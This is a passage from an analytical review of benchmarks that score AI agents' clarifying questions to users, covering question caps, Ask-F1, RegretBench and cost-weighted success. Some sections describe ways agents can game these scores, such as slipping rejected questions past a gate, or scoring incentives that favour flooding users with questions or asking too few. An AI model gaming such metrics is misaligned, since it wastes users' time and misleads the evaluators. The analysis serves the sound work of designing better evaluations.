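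The averages also hide large differences between domains. On WebShop, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can give several preferences in one reply. In the other three domains, it kept 20% to 35%. A cap of three on WebShop raised the cost by 10% compared with no cap. A cap can only remove questions, so the increase must have come from telling the agents about it, which they apparently took as a suggestion to ask three.

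The savings fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17% when each required exchange, such as an identity check, also counts as one unit of user effort. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 discretionary questions per task but sent about 12 exempt messages. It makes sense not to penalize the agent for these messages, but the user still has to deal with them.

### Asking better questions

A cap limits how many questions an agent asks, but the agent still has to choose which ones to ask. Zhang and colleagues tried three other ways to improve its choices. Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by 16% and lowered reward by 2.4 points.

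The second method adapted the value-of-information rule. Before asking for clarification, the agent listed up to five things the user might mean, predicted the user's replies to several possible questions, and estimated how much each question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. If the best question would raise it by more than about 0.27 on average, the agent asked it. This check raised the cost by 4% and lowered the reward by 2 points.

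Part of the problem was that agents could get around the gate. On the customer-support tasks, an agent could still send a rejected question after two failed attempts to revise it, and confirmations and suggestions bypassed the gate. But a stricter version also did badly. Under the same caps, three GPT models asked as often with the gate as without it, but with the gate the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and they earned 4.6 fewer points of reward at equal cost.

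This is weak evidence against the rule itself, because the gate estimated how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty rather than how much it would improve the outcome. Among the questions the original gate approved, its estimates had no correlation with the judge's value ratings.

The third method, memory-guided review, worked better. Before the agent asks a discretionary question, a second call to the same model compares it with a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the tools have found. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. At the same caps, this reduced the cost by a further 12.7% and the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above.

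Without memory, the reviewer removed good and bad questions about equally. When GPT-6 Astra worked on telecom tasks, repeated questions about the user's phone line fell from 36% without memory to 1% with it.

Review mostly reduced the number of questions rather than improving results. The reviewed agent earned 0.2 points more than a capped agent that demanded the same effort from users, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8. The improvement in the questions themselves is also uncertain. On a sample of 1,989 questions, review raised value by 3.5 points in the main judge's ratings and by 0.7 in Grok-4.6's, the latter with an interval that includes zero. Grok-4.6's value ratings matched those of human annotators less often (77% compared with 90%), so the main judge's ratings probably deserve more weight. However, the main judge had an advantage because its developers wrote the rating instructions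 while testing them on it.

The models differed far more than the methods did. The table shows how many points of reward each model gained from asking questions, in total and per unit of cost.

| Model | Cost per task, no cap | Gain from asking | Gain per unit, no cap | Gain per unit, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.95 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok-4.6 | 4.08 | 29.7 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
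| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.49 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.29 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.82 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.75 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.72 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.31 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of user effort as any other model. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how well it uses them. Llama 3.3 demanded the least effort from users, which a price per question would reward, but it also gained very little from asking.

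The judge is an OpenAI model, and it favored OpenAI models' questions on readability slightly more than people did. That could affect close comparisons of how much effort different models' questions demand, but it can't explain a gap this large, especially as Grok-4.6 comes from another company.

Because of these differences, no single cap on questions suits every model. At a price of 0.03, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A common cap low enough for GPT-4.1 would prevent GPT-6 Astra from asking questions well worth their price.

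### Questions the agent never asks

The cost and value ratings cover only the questions that an agent sends. An agent could ask one excellent question, get a perfect value rating and miss six other things it needed to know. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured recall on WebShop, where they knew exactly what each shopper had left out:

recall = requirements the shopper disclosed / requirements missing from her request.

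Each request left out 7.1 requirements on average, such as a size or a price limit. Even agents with no cap learned only 31.1% of them, so on these tasks asking too little was a bigger problem than asking too much. With caps, recall averaged 28.3%, and memory-guided review reduced it to 22.6%. Part of that drop came from asking fewer questions, but recall was still 2.9 points lower with the same number of questions.

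The reviewer mistook information about the available products for information about what the shopper wanted. If a product page listed the available waist sizes, the reviewer might block a question about the shopper's size because it treated the question as already answered. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked concerned requirements that the shopper had not yet disclosed. The value ratings did not show this problem because the questions it allowed were good.

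Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give a proper reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. On three GPT models, recall rose from 27.9% to 33.2% and reward rose by 5.2 points. They applied the new rule only to WebShop because in development tests it seemed to lower the reward on retail tasks by 9.4 points, although that estimate was very uncertain.

The designers could measure recall because they had removed the requirements themselves. Nobody has a complete list of what a real user left unsaid. The simulated users were also unusually reserved. If an agent wrote that it needed a booking code but didn't directly ask for it, the user had instructions to reply "Okay — what do you need from me?" and withhold the code.

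In a smaller test with two of the models on the support tasks, using the benchmarks' original instructions for the simulated user reduced the cost of unlimited asking by 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for GPT-4.1. Caps still reduced cost, but memory-guided review with one question, which had raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points, now lowered it by 2.5. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of user is more realistic and recommend testing agents with both.

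Caps on questions helped agents less on longer research tasks. Across five models, caps of one to eight questions lowered the average cost by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. At a price of 0.03, the caps left users slightly worse off than unlimited asking. The simulated user in these tasks had between 2 and 20 useful clues and usually revealed one per question, so an agent was likely to miss a clue it needed for each question it didn't ask.

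## Scoring whether each question was needed

An evaluator who knows which facts a request leaves out can check each question against those facts instead of setting a price. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a missing fact, and recall is the share of the missing facts that the agent obtains. For example, the traveller's request might leave out the date, the airport and whether she will pay a change fee. If the agent asks about the date, the airport, her seat and her meal, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%.

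Benchmarks often combine the two numbers into one score. The formula for doing so brings back a price per question, although nobody chose it.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The best-known example is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from the data company Scale AI (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It uses 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could already solve. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be in a question about motor racing. Another 36% are requests with several possible meanings, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

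Agents can find many of the gaps only after they start working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps under normal conditions, but only 11% when it could read the request and ask questions but not look at the database. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. Reference models could pass a task no more than 5% of the time without a way to ask questions.

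The agent asks its questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool rejects overly broad questions in the same way, and it gives at most one answer per message, so an agent can't reduce its question count by bundling questions. When Trinh and colleagues compared the tool with human judgments, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

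The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%, as they report. An ordinary average would be 44%.

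The table combines the results for both kinds of task. A task counts as solved if the model got it right in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Ask-F1 (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 49 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 | 48 | 43 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 50 | 42 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62 | 29 | 40 | 15 |
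| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23 | 42 | 30 | 21 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 | 28 | 23 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41 | 12 | 19 | 7 |

Missing information was the main obstacle. Four of these models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks when they were given all the missing information in advance. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the coding tasks.

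Agents with opposite faults can get similar Ask-F1 scores. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored two points apart, but GLM-5.1 wasted three-quarters of its questions, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one or two per task and missed most of the gaps. GLM-5.1 solved five times as many tasks, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task and wasted questions don't harm the result.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, while GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved and not Ask-F1 scores, since GPT-5.4 has 9.7% on the same list. The set-up may also have changed, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% there and 24% in the paper. Even so, a model can hardly solve three-quarters of these tasks without finding most of the gaps, so recall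 must have risen a lot. The share of tasks solved does not measure how many needless questions the new models ask.

*FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned 49 real customer projects, such as planning where to store goods in a warehouse, into tasks for agents. The engineers who had done the original work listed 266 requirements that the customers had not stated but that could affect whether they accepted the result. GPT-6 Astra asked about 84% to 85% of these requirements, depending on the software it ran in, but only 37% to 38% of its questions matched any of them. Its Ask-F1, which combines these two measures, was 49% to 50%.

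None of the 18 combinations of model and software had a precision above 40%. Recall was closely related to the quality of the finished work (a rank correlation of 0.83), but precision was not, so the better agents asked about more of what mattered while wasting just as large a share of their questions. The set-up probably encouraged unnecessary questions. Agents were instructed to clarify everything before starting, and they put nearly all their useful questions into the first message, so they could not use one answer to choose the next question.

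### The price hidden in Ask-F1

Suppose a task has g gaps and the agent has asked n questions, of which k were useful, each filling one gap. Precision is then k/n and recall is k/g, and the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2k / (n + g).

The assumption fits HiL-Bench well. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, and 54.3% were useful. That makes 2.4 useful questions per task for an average of 4.0 gaps, which matches its reported recall of 61%.

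Let F be the agent's current score and p the chance that its next question will be useful. After that question, the expected score is 2(k + p) / (n + g + 1), which differs from F by

(2p − F) / (n + g + 1).

A useful answer therefore adds 2 / (n + g + 1), and every question, useful or not, subtracts F / (n + g + 1). The next question raises the expected score only if p is greater than F/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general version for programs that sort items into two classes. If its probabilities are accurate, such a program should mark an item as positive when the item's probability of being positive is at least half the best F1 the program can achieve. The paper notes that this threshold depends on how well the program does on everything else, whereas with fixed penalties for errors it would depend only on those penalties.

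This scoring gives an odd result for questions to a user. Take the agent that found four of five gaps with 50 questions, for a score of 14.5%, and another that found four of five with only five questions, for a score of 80%. Suppose each could ask one more question with a 20% chance of finding the last gap. Asking would raise the first agent's expected score to 15.0% but lower the second's to 76.4%, so only the first should ask. The second agent should ask only if the question has more than a 40% chance of finding the gap, while the first needs a chance of only about 7%, although the user who has already answered 50 questions is surely more tired.

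The threshold can't exceed 50%, since no score exceeds 100%, and it is zero until the agent has asked something useful. An agent that can't tell good questions from bad ones should therefore ask all of them, as Lipton and colleagues also proved in their setting. If four of 20 plausible questions would each fill a different one of four gaps, an agent that picks ten at random has an expected score of 29%, and one that asks all 20 scores 33%. Trinh and colleagues write that the harmonic mean prevents agents from gaming the score by flooding the user with questions. Flooding does score badly, but an agent with no judgment about questions can expect to score even worse by asking fewer.

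Combining precision and recall differently would change how likely a question must be to be useful before asking it raises the score. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a precision of 55% and a recall of 14%, for an Ask-F1 of 22%, so any further question with more than an 11% chance of being useful would have raised its score on average. If the score were precision multiplied by recall, the threshold would be half the precision, or 28%, according to a derivation in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023). The higher threshold would discourage questions from a model that already asks too few.

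Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight. To maximise its score, an airline's agent with an Ask-F1 of 60% should ask about the traveller's meal when there is a 40% chance that the request left out something she cares about, but not ask whether she accepts losing her fare when there is a 20% chance that she doesn't. Equal weights are easier to defend within HiL-Bench, where any unfilled gap makes the solution wrong.

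The fourth answer may be worth more than the first three. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra random portions of the customer's answers on four of their projects. On a scale where the engineers' own solution scores 1, its work scored 0.06 with no answers, 0.35 with half of them and 0.87 with all of them. The last quarter of the answers produced half of the gain, while recall would have risen by the same amount with each quarter. Four projects are too few to estimate how quality rises with the share of answers, but the pattern is clear in one of them, where every run scored zero with half the answers or fewer and the score with all of them was 0.97.

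### Training on the score

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a task, which gives the model little to learn from, so they built a reward with more frequent feedback:

- +0.3 for a question that targets an unfilled gap;
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered;
- at the end, the share of gaps found.

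Unlike Ask-F1, this reward sets a nearly fixed threshold for when a question is worth asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question with probability p of finding a gap is worth asking if 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. The threshold is 14% with three gaps and 17% with five, however well the agent has done so far. Under Ask-F1, the threshold is 15% only when the agent's score is about 31%. Once its score was higher than that, a model that followed the training reward perfectly would ask some questions that lower its Ask-F1.

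The model trained on 120 tasks of one kind and then worked on 30 new tasks of each kind. Its precision and recall both improved, and it solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The rise in precision shows that it wasn't just asking more questions. But every task in training and testing had at least three gaps, so the model never had to recognize a request with nothing missing.

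The same limitation affects a later experiment, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on HiL-Bench tasks in the software people actually use them in: GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. With the standard settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 3%. When told that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, Codex solved 53% and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. With such instructions, Claude Code solved only 12% and asked about one more question than before. An agent told it must ask would probably ask many pointless questions on complete requests, but this test could not have detected them.

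### Adding requests with nothing missing

A test can detect pointless questions if it includes both complete and incomplete requests and reports a separate rate for each, as Liu and Han's does. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) also reports both rates, alongside its own benchmark, AskBench.

AskBench consists of 400 exam-style questions from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning with important details removed, and another 400 with false claims added, so it has no complete requests. A model has three turns and must answer by the last. Coverage is the share of answered items on which the model resolved everything on a checklist of missing details or false claims before answering. The redundant-question rate is the share of items on which it kept asking after resolving everything on the checklist, so a useless question asked earlier doesn't count.

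Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57% of the items with missing details right with a coverage of only 12%, so it mostly guessed or worked around what it didn't know. Zhao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask about the points on the checklist. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 62% and its coverage from 21% to 68%, while its redundant-question rate rose from 0.3% to 3%. A version trained to correct false claims had a coverage of 81% on the same items and a redundant-question rate of 14%, but it was no more accurate.

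Zhao and colleagues measured the paired rates on IN3, an older set of tasks that other researchers had labelled vague or clear. The last column is the unweighted average of the two rates, which corresponds to Liu and Han's decision accuracy.

| Model | Asks on vague tasks (%) | Answers clear tasks directly (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8 | 100 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.7 | 100 | 58.8 |
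| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64.7 | 100 | 82.4 |
| AskToAct-7B | 76.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing details | 94.1 | 62.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false claims | 100 | 50.0 | 75.0 |

By this average, training made the small model slightly worse. It asked more often on vague tasks, but it also asked on three or four of every eight clear ones. The figures are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests that the test had only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so their exact values deserve little weight. They also depend on the rules of the conversation. In a stricter version with two turns, Gemini asked on 71% of the vague tasks instead of 12%, and still answered every clear one directly.

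One would expect the change to go in this direction, because the reward subtracted 2 points for answering before the last turn and only 0.8 for a question that missed everything on the checklist, and the training examples all had something missing or wrong. Zhao and colleagues treat direct answers on clear tasks as a secondary measure and suggest adjusting the model's caution to the user's patience. Whether the model also became better at telling vague tasks from clear ones is a separate question. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask and tests them on IN3, reports that methods with similar rates of asking on vague tasks can differ substantially in how often they make the right choice overall.

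*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, November 2026) describes a larger test of the same kind, with 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. In 760 of them, lawyers left out facts needed for the answer, such as how fast a driver was going, and each of these has a matching version with the facts included. Without web search, 19 models asked nothing in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios and asked needlessly in about 28% of the complete ones. Both errors are common, and a benchmark made up only of incomplete requests would have missed the needless questions.

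### Judging a question before or after its answer

All these scores need a rule for deciding which questions were needed. A rule that counts a question as needed only if the answer changes what the agent does would penalize reasonable caution. Suppose the airline's agent is 95% sure that the traveller means Thursday. She can't get her money back, so the penalty for a wrong booking is 100, while the penalty for a question is 1. Asking avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the agent should ask. Nineteen times out of twenty, she will confirm Thursday, and the agent will make the booking it would have made anyway.

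If a question counts as needed only when the answer changes what the agent does, 95% of these well-judged questions will count as needless. That share grows as the stakes rise. With a possible loss of 1,000, a 1% chance that the default is wrong justifies asking, and 99 answers in 100 will confirm the default.

HiL-Bench partly avoids this because its designers list the gaps beforehand, so a question about a listed gap counts as useful even if the agent had already guessed the answer. However, Trinh and colleagues leave likely defaults off the list, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess them. An agent that checks the port before changing a live system would be told that its question is irrelevant, and its precision would fall. Most questions about defaults probably do waste the user's time, but the score equally penalizes the few that guard against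 a serious mistake.

*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, is stricter still. It lowers an agent's precision for asking about anything the agent could have inferred from the user's history. The agent that is right nine times in ten about the traveller's preference for evening flights would lose points for checking that preference, however expensive the ticket.

Users want some of the questions that look needless. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been legitimate confirmations. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the step first,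 mostly to confirm it.

Judging in hindsight can also excuse an agent that should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving first-person images of the user's surroundings. It reviewed 78 successful runs by four models and recorded what the agent knew when it picked an item. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request, and the agent simply picked the right one. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three runs. Judged by the result, the agent didn't need to ask in any of those 69 runs.

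Some of them may not have needed to ask. Of the 112 runs, 78 succeeded, so one item was probably often the more likely choice, and a wrong pick that the user can undo may bother the user less than a question would. A label that records only whether the request was ambiguous isn't enough to determine whether a question was needed.

Running the same request many times would remove much of the luck. The evaluator could make Thursday the right answer in 19 runs and Friday in one, then average the results, so that an agent that always checks gets credit for the one booking it saves. The average would have to include the size of the loss, because the success rate alone would rise by only five percentage points.

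Alternatively, a judge can rate each question on what the agent knew before the reply, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ratings of value. This is harder to reproduce than scoring against a fixed list of gaps, because the judge has to estimate how likely the default was to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would have done. But an evaluator who has both numbers can calculate what the question was worth and compare it with the burden on the user, without labeling it as needed or needless.

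## Subtracting the cost of questions from task success

An evaluator who wants a single number for an agent's results and the burden it puts on the user has to combine the two. The general name for such a score is cost-weighted success. Suppose an agent completes a share S of its tasks, asks n questions about each, and would complete a share S₀ if it never asked. Evaluators mostly use one of these formulas:

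- subtraction: S − c × n, where c is the price per question;
- discount: S × e^(−w × n), where w determines how much of a success each question takes away;
- gain per question: (S − S₀) / n.

Suppose the airline's agent gets 60% of its bookings right without asking anything, and 80% if it asks three questions about each. With c = 0.1, subtraction gives the asking agent 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. With w = 0.1, the discount gives it 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59. The silent agent scores higher in both cases, though only slightly under the discount. The two agents would tie at a c of about 0.067 or a w of about 0.096. The gain per question is also 0.067, but choosing between the agents still requires deciding how much to penalise each question.

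The number of questions an agent should ask also depends on the formula. Suppose the first question raises the success rate from 60% to 72%, the second to 78% and the third to 80%.

| Questions | Success (%) | Subtraction, c = 0.03 | Subtraction, c = 0.1 | Discount, w = 0.1 | Gain per question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 12.0 |
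| 2 | 78 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 6.7 |

Gain per question is highest after one question, regardless of the price set on each question. Because it is an average, it falls whenever a question adds less than the earlier ones did. An agent tuned to maximize it would ask the easiest useful question and stop, even if the next one were well worth the user's time.

The discount has a different flaw, because it penalises questions less when the agent is likely to fail. A question raises the expected score only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than e^w, which is about 1.105 when w is 0.1. So the discount rewards a question that raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, but not one that raises it from 80% to 88%. Questions on a task that is certain to fail don't lower the score at all. For example, two agents could each get 80 of 100 flight bookings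 right and each ask 300 questions. One asks three questions about every booking. The other asks none about the 80 it gets right and 15 about each of the 20 it gets wrong. Subtraction gives both agents 0.50. The discount gives the first 0.59 and the second 0.80, because the second agent loses nothing for questioning travellers whose flights it then gets wrong.

The discount also subtracts less for each further question. At 80% success, the first question lowers the score by 0.076 and the third by 0.062, although a real user probably minds the third more.

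### Reward and regret in RegretBench

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, use subtraction. Their benchmark, RegretBench, appeared in July 2026 and consists of requests with several plausible meanings, such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" More than one fort has that name, and the benchmark secretly picks one. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers, with GPT-5 Nano playing the user. The reward is

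R = U − λ × (tokens the assistant writes) − penalties,

where U is 1 if the model settles on the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. The penalties are for questions that don't help to separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and failing to answer before the limit. A model also loses points when the user's reply is vague, off-topic or contradictory, which may not be the model's fault.

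Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the model. The planner is a program that uses the benchmark's list of possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them. Normalized regret divides regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer, so 0 means the model does as well as the planner, 1 means it does only as well as the best immediate answer, and values above 1 mean it does worse than the best immediate answer.

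The table shows seven of the 16 configurations that Ta and colleagues tested, with ranks out of 16.

| Model | Success in % (rank) | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward (rank) | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9 (1) | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 (1) | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 79.9 (2) | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.57 (6) | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5 (4) | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 (14) | 0.97 |
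| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 (5) | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 (2) | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4 (8) | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 (3) | 0.64 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5 (10) | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 (16) | 8.75 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1 (16) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 (15) | 1.02 |

(The published figures for the two K2 models don't quite add up to their rewards.)

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 succeed equally often, but Scout asks almost twice as many questions and drops from fourth place to fourteenth. The penalties account for slightly more than half of the gap between their rewards, and tokens account for the rest. Measured by normalized regret, Scout did barely better than if it had answered immediately.

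Ranking the models by regret gives almost the same order as ranking them by reward, because the two sum to almost exactly 1 for every model except K2-V2. This means that the planner earns nearly the maximum reward and loses almost nothing to question costs. No model could reach zero regret, because the planner picks its questions from a list while the models have to write theirs out, and even the most concise model lost 0.10 to question costs.

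The deduction is also a doubtful measure of the user's burden. It covers what the assistant writes but not what the user writes back, which Feng and colleagues recorded separately. Much of it is also unrelated to questions. K2-V2 asked practically none, yet it had a larger deduction for tokens than GPT-4.1, which asked more than one per request.

Ta and colleagues don't say whether the tokens include reasoning that the user never sees. The results suggest that for most models they don't. Three models appear both with and without reasoning, and each cost slightly less with it: 0.131 against 0.178 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.114 against 0.126 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and 0.099 against 0.103 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Charging for reasoning would surely have raised their costs. K2-Think is the exception, at more than 1.1 per question compared with about 0.1 for Scout. Most likely, K2-Think wrote its reasoning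 into its visible output and was charged for all of it. At Scout's rate, its reward would have been about −0.15 instead of −4.24. It would still have come last, because it asked four questions per request and incurred heavy penalties, but most of the −4.24 probably comes from text that a product would hide from the user.

Deducting for questions can also raise a model's reward even though it gets worse at the task. Adding a sample dialogue to Qwen 3.5 Flash's instructions reduced its success from 71.1% to 69.3%, but its reward rose from 0.566 to 0.571 because it asked less. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on λ and the penalties.

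The simulated user's behavior also affects scores. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick tied at about 0.565 with a cooperative user, but with one who sometimes contradicted herself, Maverick scored 0.49 and Qwen 0.40. Maverick's success rate hardly changed, so nearly all of its drop came from the extra questions and penalties. When a user gives poor answers, each question helps less and the model asks more of them, so a model can look inefficient simply because its user was hard to understand.

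Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible in the wording, so RegretBench has no complete requests.

### Prices fixed by type of question

*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) uses the discount. It tests simulated household robots that have to find one particular object. (A different team built AskBench.) The robot is told only "Find a laptop", and the building may contain ten laptops. It can ask an all-knowing helper four types of question, each with its own weight.

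| The robot asks | Weight | Share of a success lost per question |
|---|---|---|
| what the object looks like | 0.182 | 17% |
| which room or area it is in | 0.162 | 15% |
| which way to go | 0.240 | 21% |
| whether the object in view is the right one | 0.103 | 10% |

An episode scores zero if the robot ends up too far from the object. Otherwise, its score is e raised to the negative sum of the question weights, so a successful episode with one question of each type scores e^(−0.687), or about 0.50.

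The weights come from 18,385 records of people giving directions or describing objects, taken equally from five older datasets. A small language model marked which clues each record contained, how important each was on a scale from 0 to 1, whether it would reduce uncertainty a lot, and which clue mattered most. For example, it rated 90% of mentions of the target's identity as highly informative, but only 5.5% of mentions of landmarks. Zhao and colleagues combined these ratings into a usefulness score for each type of question, then rescaled the scores to a range they chose. The data therefore determine which types of question carry larger penalties, but not how large the penalties are overall.

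Zhao and colleagues locked the weights, and the assignment of clues to question types, before testing any robot. They point out that if they could change these after seeing results, they could tune the score to favour a particular method. Locking also stops a robot's designer from setting low prices for the questions that robot asks. This is a good rule for any evaluation with prices, because a modest change in price can reverse a ranking, as it does in the booking example.

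However, these penalties measure how much help the robot received, not how much trouble it caused the user. Directions carry the largest penalty because they give away the route. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule, penalizing a question more if its answer is of little use. Both rules are defensible, but for different purposes. Penalizing the most helpful answers most makes sense for testing how well a robot navigates alone, but not for protecting the user's time, since pointing down a corridor is no more work than describing a laptop.

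The main experiment had 500 episodes, and an agent succeeded if it stopped within 1.5 metres of the object. Four existing navigation agents could first ask unlimited questions. They then had a question budget and could see the relative prices.

| Agent | Questions: free → priced | Success in %: free → priced | Weighted success: free → priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.25 → 3.44 | 26.7 → 26.0 | 6.4 → 15.9 |
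| COIN | 9.06 → 2.61 | 18.6 → 13.0 | 3.7 → 9.2 |
| MapGPT | 8.87 → 3.28 | 15.9 → 16.5 | 3.6 → 10.2 |
| NavGPT | 9.02 → 3.21 | 14.8 → 14.3 | 3.1 → 8.9 |

Three of the four agents succeeded almost as often when they asked roughly a third as many questions, so most of their questions had been useless. COIN stopped asking for directions and its success rate fell by 5.6 points, but its weighted score more than doubled.

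Zhao and colleagues' agent, TANDEM, succeeded in 35.3% of episodes and asked 3.57 questions on average, for a weighted score of 21.4. It asked 2.3 questions in easy episodes and 5.3 in hard ones. Nearly all of that increase came from checking whether an object was the right one, which makes sense when there are many similar objects. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues argue that a uniform price per question would penalize hard episodes too much.

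A version of TANDEM that asked no questions succeeded in 20.0% of episodes but has a reported weighted score of 14.2, although the formula should make the two figures equal for an agent that asks nothing. This version received a full description of the object at the start, and the 5.8-point difference is almost exactly the combined penalty for one question about appearance and one about the room. Perhaps the study penalized it for the description.

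The conclusion depends on the charge. Without it, the silent version would score 20.0 and the full agent 21.4, so asking questions would barely improve the score. If success means stopping within 3 metres, the silent version would score higher, at 49.2 to 40.8. The reported figures show the full agent ahead in both cases.

### Gain per question in LHAW

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report gain per question, which avoids setting a price. They took long tasks from three benchmarks, covering tool use, office work and coding, and deleted one or two pieces of information from each to make 285 incomplete versions. Each model tried every version three times without a user and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

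Gain per question is the rise in the score, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions asked in all attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked 186 questions in 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, and its average progress rose by 23.3 points, or 0.13 per question. Doubling the number of attempts would double the number of questions and halve the figure, so small differences between benchmarks of different sizes mean little.

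The table shows the gain in tasks solved on two of the benchmarks. All five models are now old.

| Model | Tool use: gain (points) | Tool use: gain per question | Office work: gain (points) | Office work: gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.0 | 0.15 | 7.1 | 0.08 |
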